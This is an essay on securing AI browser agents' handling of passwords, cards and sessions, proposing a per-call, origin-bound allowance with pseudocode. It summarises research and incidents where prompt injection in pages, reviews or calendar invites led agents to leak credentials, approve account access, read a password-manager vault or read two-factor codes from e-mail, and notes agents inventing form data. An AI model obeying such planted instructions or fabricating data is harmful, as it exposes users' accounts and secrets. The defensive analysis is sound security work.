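The simplest way to lift a default block for one call is to add a flag, perhaps named `allow_sensitive`, to the tool that fills in fields. The flag stays off unless the model turns it on. When the tool blocks an attempt to fill the password box on rail.example, the error message mentions the flag, and the agent is supposed to ask the user before repeating the call with the flag on.

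This prevents some accidents. An agent that fills in a whole form at once would have to make a second call to enter a card number, and the flag makes that call easy to find in a log. But nothing forces the agent to ask the user first. The model writes the arguments of its own calls, and the pages it reads influence what it writes. The agents that Guo and colleagues lured to false login pages had already concluded that the task needed a login, so most would probably have turned on the flag too.

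Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls it circular to let a model set the limits on its own calls, because whatever corrupts the call can also corrupt the limits.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

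Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

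Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but every rule he tried either missed a sensitive file or blocked a legitimate one. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but soon found that some needed more.

An agent on rail.example is in a similar position, because the user gives it access to the password and the page determines where it types. Turning on `allow_sensitive` shows that the model is trying to enter a secret, but not that the user agreed to it.

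Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the output file. Nobody could then use the company's authority to reach the billing records by typing the file's name. For the same reason, an allowance should name the secret and the box that the user has approved, not only switch off a rule.

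Tymshare could predict what its compiler would do with a given file name, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run, and that an attacker's request can arrive inside an ordinary e-mail or document. A developer can't reliably fix these problems inside the model, so the check has to run outside it.

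Mellafe Zuvic looked for such a check in the public code of three packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

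The study's own program, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written in advance. It also refused 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. One person wrote both the program and its small tests, so the perfect scores show that the approach works but not how well it would withstand other attackers.

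In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls at an average rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for flagship models. If the protection relies on a flag that the model sets, a developer could therefore weaken it by switching to a cheaper model, without changing the tool.

Because of a bug, an earlier version of ScopeGate allowed payments whose amount was "not a number". It blocked only amounts greater than a limit, and "not a number" isn't greater than anything. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a real number within the limit, and it treats every error as a refusal. A password check should work the same way and allow typing only after it has confirmed each condition.

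### Only the user can grant it

The user's permission has to reach the tool through a channel that the model can't write to. A line in the conversation saying that the user agreed isn't enough, because the model could have written it or copied it from a page. The program running the agent should show the permission prompt and pass the user's answer straight to the tool. It should also get the origin shown in the prompt from the browser, not from the model.

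In 1Password's integration with Claude, Claude asks for access to a login, the user approves the request in 1Password's desktop app, and 1Password fills in the page. The approval never passes through the conversation.

An agent that controls the whole desktop could click "Allow" itself, even in a separate window, so approval needs to require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or an answer on the user's phone. Approval links have a similar weakness. GitHub (2025) describes a server for agents that, by default, blocks a call that would put an exposed secret in a public repository. The response includes a link for users who want to proceed anyway. If the agent also controlled a browser where the user was signed in to GitHub, it might be able to open the link itself.

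A draft of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, bars servers from collecting passwords or payment credentials through an ordinary form in the agent's software. The server must instead send the user to a separate web address, and the software must clearly display the domain. This rule covers secrets that a tool requests, but not secrets that an agent types into a web page.

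### One field, one origin, one secret

A page can change between the user's approval and the agent's next call. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 10 open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real sites. Some pages moved or covered a button after the agent had looked, some changed a price, and some let a one-time code or puzzle expire. Every agent failed on at least one kind of change.

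Agents that clicked at screen coordinates were vulnerable whenever the layout moved, because a click at the same coordinates could land on something else. Agents that identified the element itself often avoided this, because if the element had disappeared, the action usually failed instead of hitting a different target. An allowance should therefore apply to one element in one loaded page, not to a screen position.

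When the user gives permission, the tool should look up the short reference that the model uses for the element and store the browser's own identifier in the allowance instead. In a form-filling example from Playwright, `e5` is the "Password" box on the first page and the time zone menu on the second, so an allowance for `e5` would carry over from one to the other.

The allowance must also name the exact origin of the frame that contains the field, the same origin used in Chromium's autofill rules. The connection must be encrypted, with a valid certificate. Password managers usually match less strictly. For example, 1Password matches logins to domains, and one domain can include many hosts.

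If the page's origin differs from the one stored with the password, the tool should refuse without showing a prompt, because a user in a hurry could approve a fake site with one click. If the railway really has moved its login to https://login.rail.example, the user will have to add that address in the password manager. This takes a minute, but the user does it away from the page where the password would be entered.

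The allowance should name one stored secret, such as "rail.example password", as well as the field and origin, and the tool should look up the value itself. If the agent could choose the secret, it could be misled into typing the user's e-mail password into the railway's login form. If a one-time code arrives by text message, the user can enter it directly in the browser or in the approval prompt, where the software keeps it only for that entry.

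*DelegateGuard* (2026), a study of permissions that agents pass to one another, supports this specificity with a proof that a permission system that ignores the content and amount of data can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. Suppose rail.example publishes travellers' reviews. If the allowance specified only the origin, a misled agent could paste the password into a review without leaving the approved site. Tying the allowance to the login box prevents that, provided the tool also checks what the agent types into every other box.

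### One use within a short time

An allowance should work only once. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists replay, in which an attacker steals a credential from an agent or tool and uses it elsewhere, among the threats to groups of agents. If the tool gave the model a code representing the permission, the code could leak just as a password can. The allowance should therefore stay in the tool, where no page or log can reveal it.

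The tool has to cancel a single-use allowance before it types, because models can send several calls at once and two calls might both find the allowance unused. If the typing then fails, the user has to approve again, which is annoying but better than two entries for one approval.

A per-call allowance needs one time limit on how long the prompt waits for an answer and another on how long the permission lasts after the user says yes. A traveller who has gone to bed might reasonably want the prompt to wait until morning, as long as the tool checks the page again after the answer. The permission needs only a few seconds, since the agent's next step is to fill in the box, but a one-minute limit leaves room for a slow model. Nobody seems to have measured the best length, and a one-time code may expire before the limit.

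### A record without the value

For each request, the tool should record the time, the agent, the origin, the field's label, the name of the secret, the user's answer and whether the entry succeeded. After a leak, this record would show which site received the password, unlike the compliance logs of the retired ChatGPT agent.

The record must not contain the secret or anything that lets a reader work it out. Hashing, which runs a value through a function that is hard to reverse, doesn't protect short values. A three-digit card security code has only 1,000 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. Card numbers aren't much safer. If a receipt shows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number, the other six have a million possible combinations, and the Luhn checksum narrows these to 100,000.

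Block's *web fillSecret* describes a tool that never logs the value it enters. The documentation recommends the ordinary typing tool for everything else, because a recording is more useful when the text is visible. This division is sensible, and a single fill tool with a per-call allowance could keep it by logging ordinary text and omitting values entered under the allowance.

### No inheritance

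A permission for one entry shouldn't pass to another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request, but not the read-only restriction on its task, to a second agent that handles finance. The finance agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. Nothing in the credential shows that the user never asked for a payment.

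*DelegateGuard* limits such chains by giving each permission a purpose and a maximum number of times that agents can pass it on. Cancelling the first permission also cancels every later one. For passwords and cards, the maximum can be zero, so if the finance agent needs the card number, it has to make its own request, and the user sees which agent is asking. *Delegation Without Trust* requires each step in a chain of agents to trace back to a human grant, and if agents can't pass permissions on, the chain has only one step.

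Permission to enter a password also shouldn't cover the same agent's later calls, such as clicking "Sign in", changing the password or making a payment. The agent's software may well allow the click without asking, but it should decide that under its rules for clicks.

### The allowance as pseudocode

The code below combines these requirements. `check` is the earlier test for sensitive fields, and the tool blocks anything that isn't clearly allowed.

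```
request(call):
    field  = the element that the call refers to now
    origin = origin of the frame that contains field
    secret = the stored secret that the call names

    if not (connection encrypted and certificate valid):   refuse
    if secret has a stored origin, and it is not origin:   refuse

    ask the user, outside the page and the model's reach,
        showing origin, secret.name and call.agent
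    if the user does not agree in time:                    refuse
    if field or origin has changed since the request:      refuse

    save allowance(call.agent, field, origin, secret.name,
                   expires = now + 60 seconds)

fill(call):
    field = the element that the call refers to now

    if the call contains plain text:
        if check(field, call.text) is not "allow":         refuse
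        type call.text into field
        return

    a = take the allowance for call.agent and call.secret
        # taking it also deletes it
    if a is missing or has expired:                        refuse
    if field is not a.field:                               refuse
    if field is hidden, disabled or read-only:             refuse
    if origin of field's frame is not a.origin:            refuse
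    if not (connection encrypted and certificate valid):   refuse

    put the value of a.secret directly into field
    record the attempt, without the value

any error in either function:                              refuse
```

The model can call both functions, but it can't create an allowance. The arguments it passes only identify a field and a stored secret, and the software checks them against what the user approved. So the tool won't type a password the user has pasted into the chat, even with the user's permission, unless the user first stores it where the tool can find it.

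### On rail.example

In a genuine login, the agent asks to enter the password at https://rail.example. The origin matches the stored one, so the user sees a prompt and agrees. Four seconds later, the agent calls `fill`. The tool uses the allowance, confirms that the box hasn't changed, enters the password and records the attempt.

When the agent asks to enter a card number such as 4111 1111 1111 1111 at a checkout, the code protects the user less than it does with a password, because a card works in any shop. The tool has no expected origin to compare the page with, so the user has to judge whether the origin shown in the prompt is the right one.

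Suppose an agent follows a link to a look-alike domain, https://rail-tickets.example, and asks to enter the railway password. The password is stored for a different origin, so the tool refuses without prompting the user. If the agent received permission on the real site but moved to the false one before using it, `fill` deletes the allowance and refuses, because the box is not the one the user approved.

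**A field swapped after approval.** After the user approves the entry, a script on the railway's page replaces the password box with a new one in the same place. The script might come from a malicious advertisement, or it might be the railway's own code redrawing the form. In both cases the tool refuses to fill the new box because its identifier is different. On a site that redraws its form often, the user may see several prompts for one login.

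If the site rejects the password and the agent tries to fill it again, the second call has no allowance to use because the first call deleted it. The agent has to make a new request, and the user can see that something went wrong.

Some legitimate forms need more than one entry. A registration page may ask for the new password twice, and a card form has fields for the number and the security code, perhaps in separate frames. One prompt could list both fields and create a separate allowance for each. Unlike a general permission to fill in the form, these allowances wouldn't cover a third field that appears later.

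A short gap remains between the final check and the entry. Jiang and colleagues built a defence that watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. They estimate it shortens the gap from several seconds to about a tenth of a second. Putting the value directly into the approved element should reduce the risk further, because a page script can't redirect it by moving keyboard focus to another box.

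### A working case

agent-browser's *Security* documents a command-line browser tool for AI agents that has several of these features. A developer can save a login under a name and later run `auth login` with that name. The tool fills in the password, and the model never sees it. The tool ignores boxes that are invisible, disabled or read-only. If the page replaces the chosen box or moves the focus elsewhere before the entry, the command fails without submitting the form.

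By default, `auth login` opens the saved address first. An optional mode stays on the current page, which helps when the user has to dismiss a consent notice to reach the form. In this mode, agent-browser compares the page's scheme, host and port with those of the saved address, and checks them again before entering each credential. But the command can include a different address to use in the comparison. If the agent writes its own commands, a misled model could therefore supply the wrong site's address and pass the check, which is a less obvious form of the problem with the `allow_sensitive` flag.

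The tool also lets developers require confirmation for chosen types of action, though this is off by default. Requiring it for `fill` covers every box, so the user would have to approve the station names too. Single key presses belong to a separate type, `interact`, so a developer who wants to control all typing has to require confirmation for both. A developer can also require confirmation each time the tool reads a credential from an outside provider, such as a password manager, which comes much closer to a per-call allowance.

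An unanswered request lapses after 60 seconds. In the basic setup, someone approves a request by running a `confirm` command with its code, but an agent that can run any command could presumably run that one too. The interactive mode is safer because it asks at a terminal and refuses automatically if there isn't one. So agent-browser can meet many of the requirements, but the developer has to turn the options on and keep the agent away from the commands that control them.

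### Tools with a per-call permission

No browser tool seems to document a per-call permission for sensitive fields that meets all of these requirements, so for now it is mainly a design pattern. Playwright has no such flag. Block uses a separate tool for secrets, meant only for scripts that load the value from a trusted source. This keeps the value out of the log but doesn't prompt the user for anything.

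1Password comes closest for logins, since the user approves access outside the model and the password manager fills in the login. GitHub applies the same general idea to code outside the browser. Its protection is on by default for agents working through its server, and a user can bypass a particular block. These products show that the individual parts work, but how people would respond to a complete version, with a new permission for every entry, is still unknown.

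### Forms that ask for more than the user supplied

An allowance for secrets doesn't stop an agent from giving away other private data. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies forms that ask for something the user hasn't supplied. In one task, a user wants to return a purchase and gives the agent a short summary with most of the details. The form asks for one more, which the agent can find only by looking through the user's account, where it also sees other orders and payment records. The form also has optional boxes with friendly hints that extra information might avoid delays.

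The researchers tested four kinds of task (job applications, returns, travel bookings and medical forms) with three agent programs and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The sites contained no hidden instructions. Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%, combining scores of 36.2% for the user's own data and 38.6% for the data of other people, such as relatives and travelling companions.

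This doesn't mean that agents leaked data in 37% of runs. The first score measures how much private data an agent disclosed when it completed the task:

*score* = (*B* + *V*) / 2

*B* is the percentage of private categories that the agent disclosed, and *V* is the same percentage weighted by sensitivity. An agent that disclosed three of ten categories, carrying half the total weight, would score (30 + 50) / 2 = 40. The second score is the percentage of other people's details that the agent disclosed. Both scores exclude runs in which the agent failed the task, so the 37% omits some leaks.

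Agents didn't always look for the missing detail. In the job application, three models made up an e-mail address instead, and the form rejected it. Telling agents which sources they could use reduced leaks but also made them worse at their tasks. With the strictest instructions, they completed 29.8% of tasks, and they finished without disclosing anything unauthorised in only 23.3% of all runs.

Cheong and colleagues therefore added a check just before submission. A separate model compared each field with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose content didn't come from that summary. In tests with three models on one agent program, the two disclosure scores fell from 32.4% to 1.2% and from 43.9% to 1.4%, while task completion stayed at 65%.

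The check worked so well partly because most of the private data was in optional fields. It always lets required fields through, since clearing them would make the form fail. One model still leaked a job title and employer by putting them in a required field. Password and card fields are normally required, so this check would pass them. Checking at submission is also too late to protect a secret, because page scripts can read it before then. The checking model also receives the form's contents, which would create another copy of the password.

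A per-call allowance should control secrets before the agent types them, while a check against the user's own information can catch extra personal details before submission. On rail.example, the latter check could clear an optional box where the agent had entered a travelling companion's phone number, which no rule about passwords would cover.

Cheong and colleagues also doubt that human approval just before submission would help much. By then, the agent has read the private records and filled in the form, so the user sees something that looks finished and only has to confirm it. They argue that approval works better when it controls which sources the agent may read. They didn't test this, but it seems right for secrets, because a prompt shown before the agent opens the password manager can still prevent the exposure.

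### Per call, per site or per session

A per-call allowance is the narrowest permission that still lets the agent enter a secret. Vendors more often offer permission for a whole site or session, which interrupts the user less:

| Permission | Prompts for a login and a card payment | What a misled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One call | One for the password, one for the card | Enter nothing more without a new prompt |
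| One site | One, on the first visit | Enter the same secrets again on that site |
| One session | One, at the start | Enter any available secret on any site it opens |

Browser Use lets developers grant a form of per-site permission by listing each secret under the web address where the agent may use it. The agent can then enter the secret without asking the user. Google Password Manager's list of approved sites in Chrome works similarly, except that the user makes the list.

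A per-site permission for passwords is less risky than it sounds, because typing a railway's password into its own login box gives the railway no new information. As long as the tool still checks the field and origin, the main risk is that the agent signs in when the task doesn't need it and then does something in the account. Someone who buys train tickets every week might reasonably accept that risk for a railway account but not for a bank account.

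Cards are different, because each entry can lead to another payment. So I would keep per-call permission for card numbers and one-time codes, and for the passwords to e-mail and bank accounts, which can give access to much else. Asking each time doesn't limit the amount, but at least the user learns that the agent is about to pay again.

Per-site permission also works badly where one origin hosts pages by many people, such as a site for personal homepages. The password would be available on every page there, including one an attacker wrote. A per-call allowance names the input box, so the user at least approves a particular page.

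A session-wide permission for secrets is hard to justify because websites and tasks change during a session, and the user gave permission before seeing any of them. If a developer wants one anyway, it should have a limit that the model can't extend. Chrome's list of origins for its agent is one example, since Google says the planning model can't add to it without approval. Google also advises other developers to restrict agents to the origins that the task needs. A per-call allowance fits well inside such a list, because it limits what the agent may type on the railway's site while the list keeps the agent there.

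## Entering a password without showing it to the model

An allowance determines whether a password may be entered at https://rail.example, but if the model enters it, the password ends up in the chat, the tool calls and the logs. To avoid this, developers can have software replace a placeholder with the real password, have a credential broker fill it in, or let the user take over and type it. Passkeys and saved sessions remove the need to enter a password.

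### Placeholders

Early versions of Browser Use show how placeholders work. The developer stored the traveller's password under a name such as `x_pass`, and the program removed the real password from any text it sent to the model. To log in, the model output an instruction to type `x_pass` into the password box, and the program then entered the real password instead.

In the current version, the model is given the names of the secrets and writes Python code that calls `type_secret('password')`, with an optional identifier for a particular box. The program can also handle one-time codes. It stores the seed, the long-lived secret from which an authenticator app calculates each six-digit code, and types only the current code. Anyone with the seed could produce new codes indefinitely.

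Before typing a secret that the developer has tied to a site, the program looks up the address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes. It gets the address from the browser rather than from the page's own scripts, which a hostile page could alter. If it can't identify the frame, it types nothing.

Browser Use's cloud service matches addresses more loosely. The developer lists host names without a scheme or port, and each name also covers its subdomains. A password for rail.example could be entered on https://login.rail.example, which is convenient, but also on any subdomain the railway let another company use.

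Both versions check the site but let the model choose which box to fill, so a misled agent could still type the railway password into a public review on rail.example.

The password can also reach the model after the program has typed it. Browser Use warns that it doesn't redact screenshots and that a script can read a field's value. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, asked the agents in seven browsers what a user had entered in a password box. ChatGPT Atlas (in Agent Mode) and Claude for Chrome both returned the hidden text. Claude said it had used a tool that reads the page's underlying structure, though the researchers caution that agents' accounts of their own behaviour aren't always reliable.

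Browser Use searches the text that returns to the model for the secret and for common altered forms of it, such as the reversed or base64 version, and replaces them with the secret's name. It redacts values shorter than four characters only where they stand alone, so a three-digit card security code inside a longer number would still reach the model.

A bigger weakness is that the real values are in the memory of the process that runs the model's code. That code can read them and could change them into a form the search doesn't detect. Placeholders therefore work well against accidental copies but offer much less protection once a hostile page is steering the model. Developers can remove one route for leaks by not giving the model screenshots, as Browser Use's older guide recommends, but the agent then struggles with pages that can only be understood visually.

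### Credential brokers

A credential broker keeps the secrets in a separate program, out of reach of any code the model writes. In 1Password's integration with Claude, a login at rail.example goes like this:

1. Claude reaches the login page and asks 1Password for access, if it likes with a short reason.
2. 1Password finds the matching login and shows it to the user in its desktop app. The user can approve it, pick a different login or refuse.
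3. Claude stops reading and tracking the page.
4. 1Password's browser extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login. It then fills in the username and password, submits the form and verifies that the submission happened.
5. 1Password reports success or failure, and Claude starts reading the page again.

If the submission fails, the extension clears the boxes before it reports the failure. Claude never returns to a page that still contains the password, so its page-reading tool cannot read it. If a broker filled the boxes but left the agent to press "Sign in", the password would be exposed for at least one step.

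Claude can see the title, username and saved websites of each login the user approved, and whether each fill worked. 1Password treats everything Claude writes in a request as an unverified claim. It uses that text to search for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so Claude can't use the reason it gives to make the prompt the user sees look like something else. A misled Claude could still give a plausible but false reason, and the user would have to notice that it was false.

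An agent could also exploit the extension's ordinary features. For example, Claude could otherwise skip the approval by clicking a suggestion that the extension places next to a login box. To prevent this, 1Password removes its interface from the page while an agent controls the tab, which it calls Agentic Mode. According to 1Password's setup guide, this happens whenever Claude controls the browser, even if the user never connected the two products. The user can't fill logins on other websites without closing Claude's tabs.

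1Password's approval lasts longer than a per-call allowance. It releases a login to one agent session, and the extension keeps the login encrypted in memory until Claude finishes the task, the browser closes or nine hours pass. A new request prompts the user again, but Claude could probably refill a login already released to the session without a new prompt. If rail.example rejected the password, the user might not know that Claude had retried it. The login can still be filled only on matching sites, so this is a much smaller risk than a session-wide permission for any secret on any site.

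For now, the integration needs a Mac and covers usernames, passwords and one-time codes. It doesn't support passkeys, and buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work.

Many agents work in a browser on somebody else's computer, so the password has to be sent there. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) introduced 1Password's solution, Secure Agentic Autofill. When the agent reports that it needs a login, 1Password finds the right one and asks the user to approve its use. The user's device then sends the login to a copy of the 1Password extension in the remote browser. The connection is encrypted with a protocol built on the Noise Framework, a set of published designs for agreeing on encryption keys, so anyone relaying the messages can't read them.

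Browserbase was the first company to offer this. Its agent, Director, submitted the login of an invented user, Sarah, to a test site after receiving it in the chat. With Agentic Autofill, Director would not have had the password.

The encryption protects the password only until it reaches the extension, where it has to become readable so that the extension can type it. This happens on a machine that Browserbase runs, so the user still has to trust Browserbase, though only for a moment rather than for as long as a chat transcript lasts.

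### Takeover

In a takeover, the user types the secret, so this method works for secrets that aren't stored in a password manager and on forms that software doesn't recognise. For example, when a task needed a login, the now-retired ChatGPT agent paused and prompted the user to take control of its remote browser through a menu. When the user handed the browser back, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, though OpenAI warned that it might have to restart the run or ask again.

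The agent took no screenshots during a takeover, but afterwards it could read anything the user had left in a text box. It is therefore safer for the user to press "Sign in" and wait for the next page before returning control.

The sign-in form in OpenAI's current cloud browser also accepts a two-factor code and supports password managers, according to Notebookcheck.

Both designs rely on the user to recognise the right site, which is harder than usual when taking over a remote browser. A password manager in the user's own browser offers the railway login only on the railway's site, so a missing suggestion is a warning even to someone who hasn't read the address. A remote browser doesn't have the user's extensions, so the user has to type or paste the password and could enter it on a copy of rail.example. The user also arrives in the middle of the task and hasn't seen which link led to the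 page.

A user can avoid much of this by typing the railway's address from memory or using a bookmark during the takeover, instead of relying on the page the agent found.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's phone, computer or password manager, called the authenticator, keeps the private key, and the website stores only the matching public key.

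To log the traveller in, rail.example sends a random challenge. The browser passes it to the authenticator along with the site's origin, and the authenticator signs it with the private key. The railway checks the signature against the public key. The private key never leaves the authenticator, so the model and page scripts cannot read it and it does not end up in logs.

Passkeys also check the origin automatically. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) explains that the browser, not the user, supplies the origin, and that a passkey for one site can't work on another. At rail-tickets.example, the authenticator would have no passkey to use. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) contrasts passkeys with passwords, which are shared secrets that criminals can steal from a site's database or try on other sites if the user has reused them.

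A passkey login can come close to a per-call allowance. The signed data records whether the user was present and whether the authenticator verified their identity, for example by fingerprint. If the railway requires both, the user must approve each login, and each approval covers only one site and can't be given by the model.

The main drawback of passkeys is that they don't work very well with agents yet. The site has to offer them, and 1Password's integration with Claude can't use them. If the browser runs in a data centre, the user can't touch a fingerprint reader on that machine. Signing in with a phone usually involves scanning a code on the screen and then connecting the phone to the browser's computer over Bluetooth, which presumably won't work if that computer is in another country. Many sites also still accept a password, so a fake page can ask for that instead.

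### Saved sessions

An agent can skip the login if the user has already signed in. Browser Use's older guide recommends reusing a login where possible instead of giving the agent a password. The developer can save the login cookies in a file, which the agent's browser then loads. The agent can also use a copy of the developer's Chrome profile or a profile stored in the cloud. OpenAI's desktop app has its own browser with separate cookies, but ChatGPT may suggest using Chrome when the user is already signed in there.

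The model doesn't see the password, and the browser sends each cookie only to the site it belongs to. A file containing only the rail.example cookies exposes one account. A copy of a whole Chrome profile exposes every account the user was signed in to, probably including e-mail, even if the agent only needs to buy a train ticket.

Cookies are also worth stealing, since a thief who has one needs neither the password nor the second factor. *Agent Authenticator* describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines and used AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Such a search would look for a file of login cookies. Some systems tie an access token to a key that stays on the user's device, so a stolen token is useless without the key, but ordinary session cookies lack this protection.

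Signing out of rail.example on a laptop may not end a session in OpenAI's cloud browser, which has its own cookies.

### A protected password and an unprotected account

All of these methods leave the agent signed in to the account, where it can do most things without a password. A page that misleads the agent can use it to do those things without a password too. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on web agents, makes this point about agents that run as browser extensions. An attacker used to have to steal a password or get around the login, but can now try to direct an agent that is already signed in.

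On rail.example, text in a traveller's review could lead the agent to cancel a booking or change the account's e-mail address, even if the password stayed hidden. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts. It is responsible for storing and filling in the login, and the agent's vendor for what happens in the account afterwards.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured how easily this can happen. The agents ran on Browser Use's framework with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, in a browser that the test server treated as signed in. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A short note on that page presented approving an access request as a routine step, but approval would let an outside program into the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work, and the page supplied an outside address that would receive the account's billing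 events.

The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the attack. No run involved a password, yet the outsider would have kept access after the agent finished. Changing the password might not remove that access, since the outsider never had the password.

Hossen then told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise such a grant. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, but in only 1 of 10 on a different version of the pages that labelled the parties more openly. The samples are small, but they suggest that a developer who tested the instruction only on the second version would have trusted it far too much.

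A check on the server worked much better. The server compared each request with a list, fixed before the agent started, of what the user's task authorised. The agents sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the server rejected it every time. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

The check was easier to perform than it would be on a real site because the experiment supplied a correct list. Real software would have to work out what "complete any pending setup" permits, and the website would have to accept and enforce the list. The test site never asked for a second login or a confirmation outside the page. A real service that did so might have stopped some of the attacks.

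### From one site to another

The same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995, stops a page from one origin reading or changing content from another, so a malicious site in one tab normally can't reach a bank account open in the next. An agent can undo this separation by reading one page and typing what it read into the other.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how far seven browsers allowed this in January and February 2026. They built pages containing frames from other origins and asked each agent to summarise the page, read what a user had typed or fill something in. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access to get around the policy. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox saw nothing inside frames and couldn't enter text in pages.

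Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete attack only on Atlas. A page took content from a frame inside it, and a frame took content from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. On the other three browsers, the agents had the necessary access but refused the researchers' instructions, which weren't meant to be sophisticated. The researchers argue that browser security now depends on how well a model resists instructions in a page. They were most worried about Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it can run scripts inside any page.

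The study describes what the agents did but often can't establish why. An agent that didn't enter text might have been unable to or might have declined, and an update could change either. Chrome's agent gained the ability to enter text during the study, and OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. Microsoft partly funded the work, and its browser was among the less exposed, but so were two others.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't contain a full working injection, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. According to a later summary by the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Perplexity also declined it. The researchers advise people to avoid these browsers for now.

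Enforcing the same-origin policy on agents seems feasible. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, a program that applies the policy to the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser. It removed every violation on the researchers' own benchmark and slowed the agent by about 2% to 6%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. Enforcing the policy would help against a malicious advertisement or a second tab, but not against the review on rail.example, which has the same origin as the account pages.

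### When the account is the password manager

The difference between protecting a password and protecting an account matters most when the account holds all the user's passwords. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, demonstrated this with Comet and 1Password. Zenity (2026) disclosed the problem in March, and its researchers presented it at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

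The researchers planted instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to handle the invitation, the agent opened the 1Password website, where the user was signed in, and read the stored passwords as it would read any other page. According to SC Media's report on the talk, the agent could also change the account's master password and take the secret key that 1Password uses for account recovery. They didn't break 1Password's encryption or its filling rules.

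1Password's extension made the attack easier. By default, it could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the user in to the 1Password website automatically, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*. A second login factor would have prevented the takeover of the whole account, but not the theft of individual passwords.

*Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) set out 1Password's position in January and described limits that still hold when an agent is misled. The extension fills logins one at a time and only on matching sites, has no command to export everything, and asks for confirmation before filling in a card. When the extension is locked, an agent can't use it.

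These limits apply to the extension, so they don't help once the agent is reading the vault on the website, where the user can normally see every password. Hall and Sen therefore recommend turning off automatic sign-in to the website. They also advise locking the extension when visiting untrusted pages and requiring confirmation before it fills in sensitive details.

The vendors left much of the protection to users. Perplexity fixed the fault in its Comet browser before the March disclosure, and Zenity praised it for using code, rather than the model, to block access to local files. Zenity found a way around that block, which Perplexity closed in February. But when The Decoder covered the case, users still had to turn on 1Password's new protections and Comet's option to block sensitive websites themselves.

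At Black Hat, Zenity also demonstrated attacks on Edge, Chrome, Atlas and the Claude extension. Google was the only one of the five vendors to fix everything Zenity reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing. Zenity has a commercial interest in the results. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but the public accounts give no success rates, so it is unclear how often they would work.

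In Zenity's attack on the Claude extension, the agent logged in to accounts with two-factor protection by waiting for the one-time codes to arrive in the user's e-mail. A signed-in mailbox can therefore defeat methods that keep codes hidden during login, because the agent can read the next code as ordinary text. It can often read password-reset links too, so someone who gives an agent access to their e-mail also gives it a way into many of their other accounts, even if a broker never releases a password.

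### Where hiding the password still protects the account

Some websites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new e-mail address or a new bank account for refunds. If the model doesn't know the password, the agent can't get past this step without the user. A misled agent on rail.example might cancel a booking but couldn't take over the account. This protection fails if the broker or placeholder tool fills in the password again without asking, which is a good reason to prefer an allowance for each entry over one for the whole session.

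Otherwise, users can limit the damage by keeping an agent signed in to few accounts and for a short time. The methods differ in how they handle the password, but a misled agent can act in the account after any of them:

| Method | What the model can see | Who checks the site | What can still go wrong with the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | The secret's name, and possibly its value in screenshots, page contents or program memory | The tool, if the developer ties the secret to a site | The agent types it into the wrong box on the right site |
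| Credential broker | The login's title, username and saved websites | The broker, and the user in the prompt | The agent may use the login again in the same session without a new prompt |
| Takeover | Nothing during typing, but anything left in the page afterwards | The user | The user types the password into a copy of the site |
| Passkey | No secret | The browser and the authenticator | The site falls back to a password, or the agent's browser can't use the passkey |
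| Saved session | No password, but possibly the cookies if the agent can read browser files | The browser, which sends cookies only to their own site | Someone steals the cookies and enters the account without logging in |

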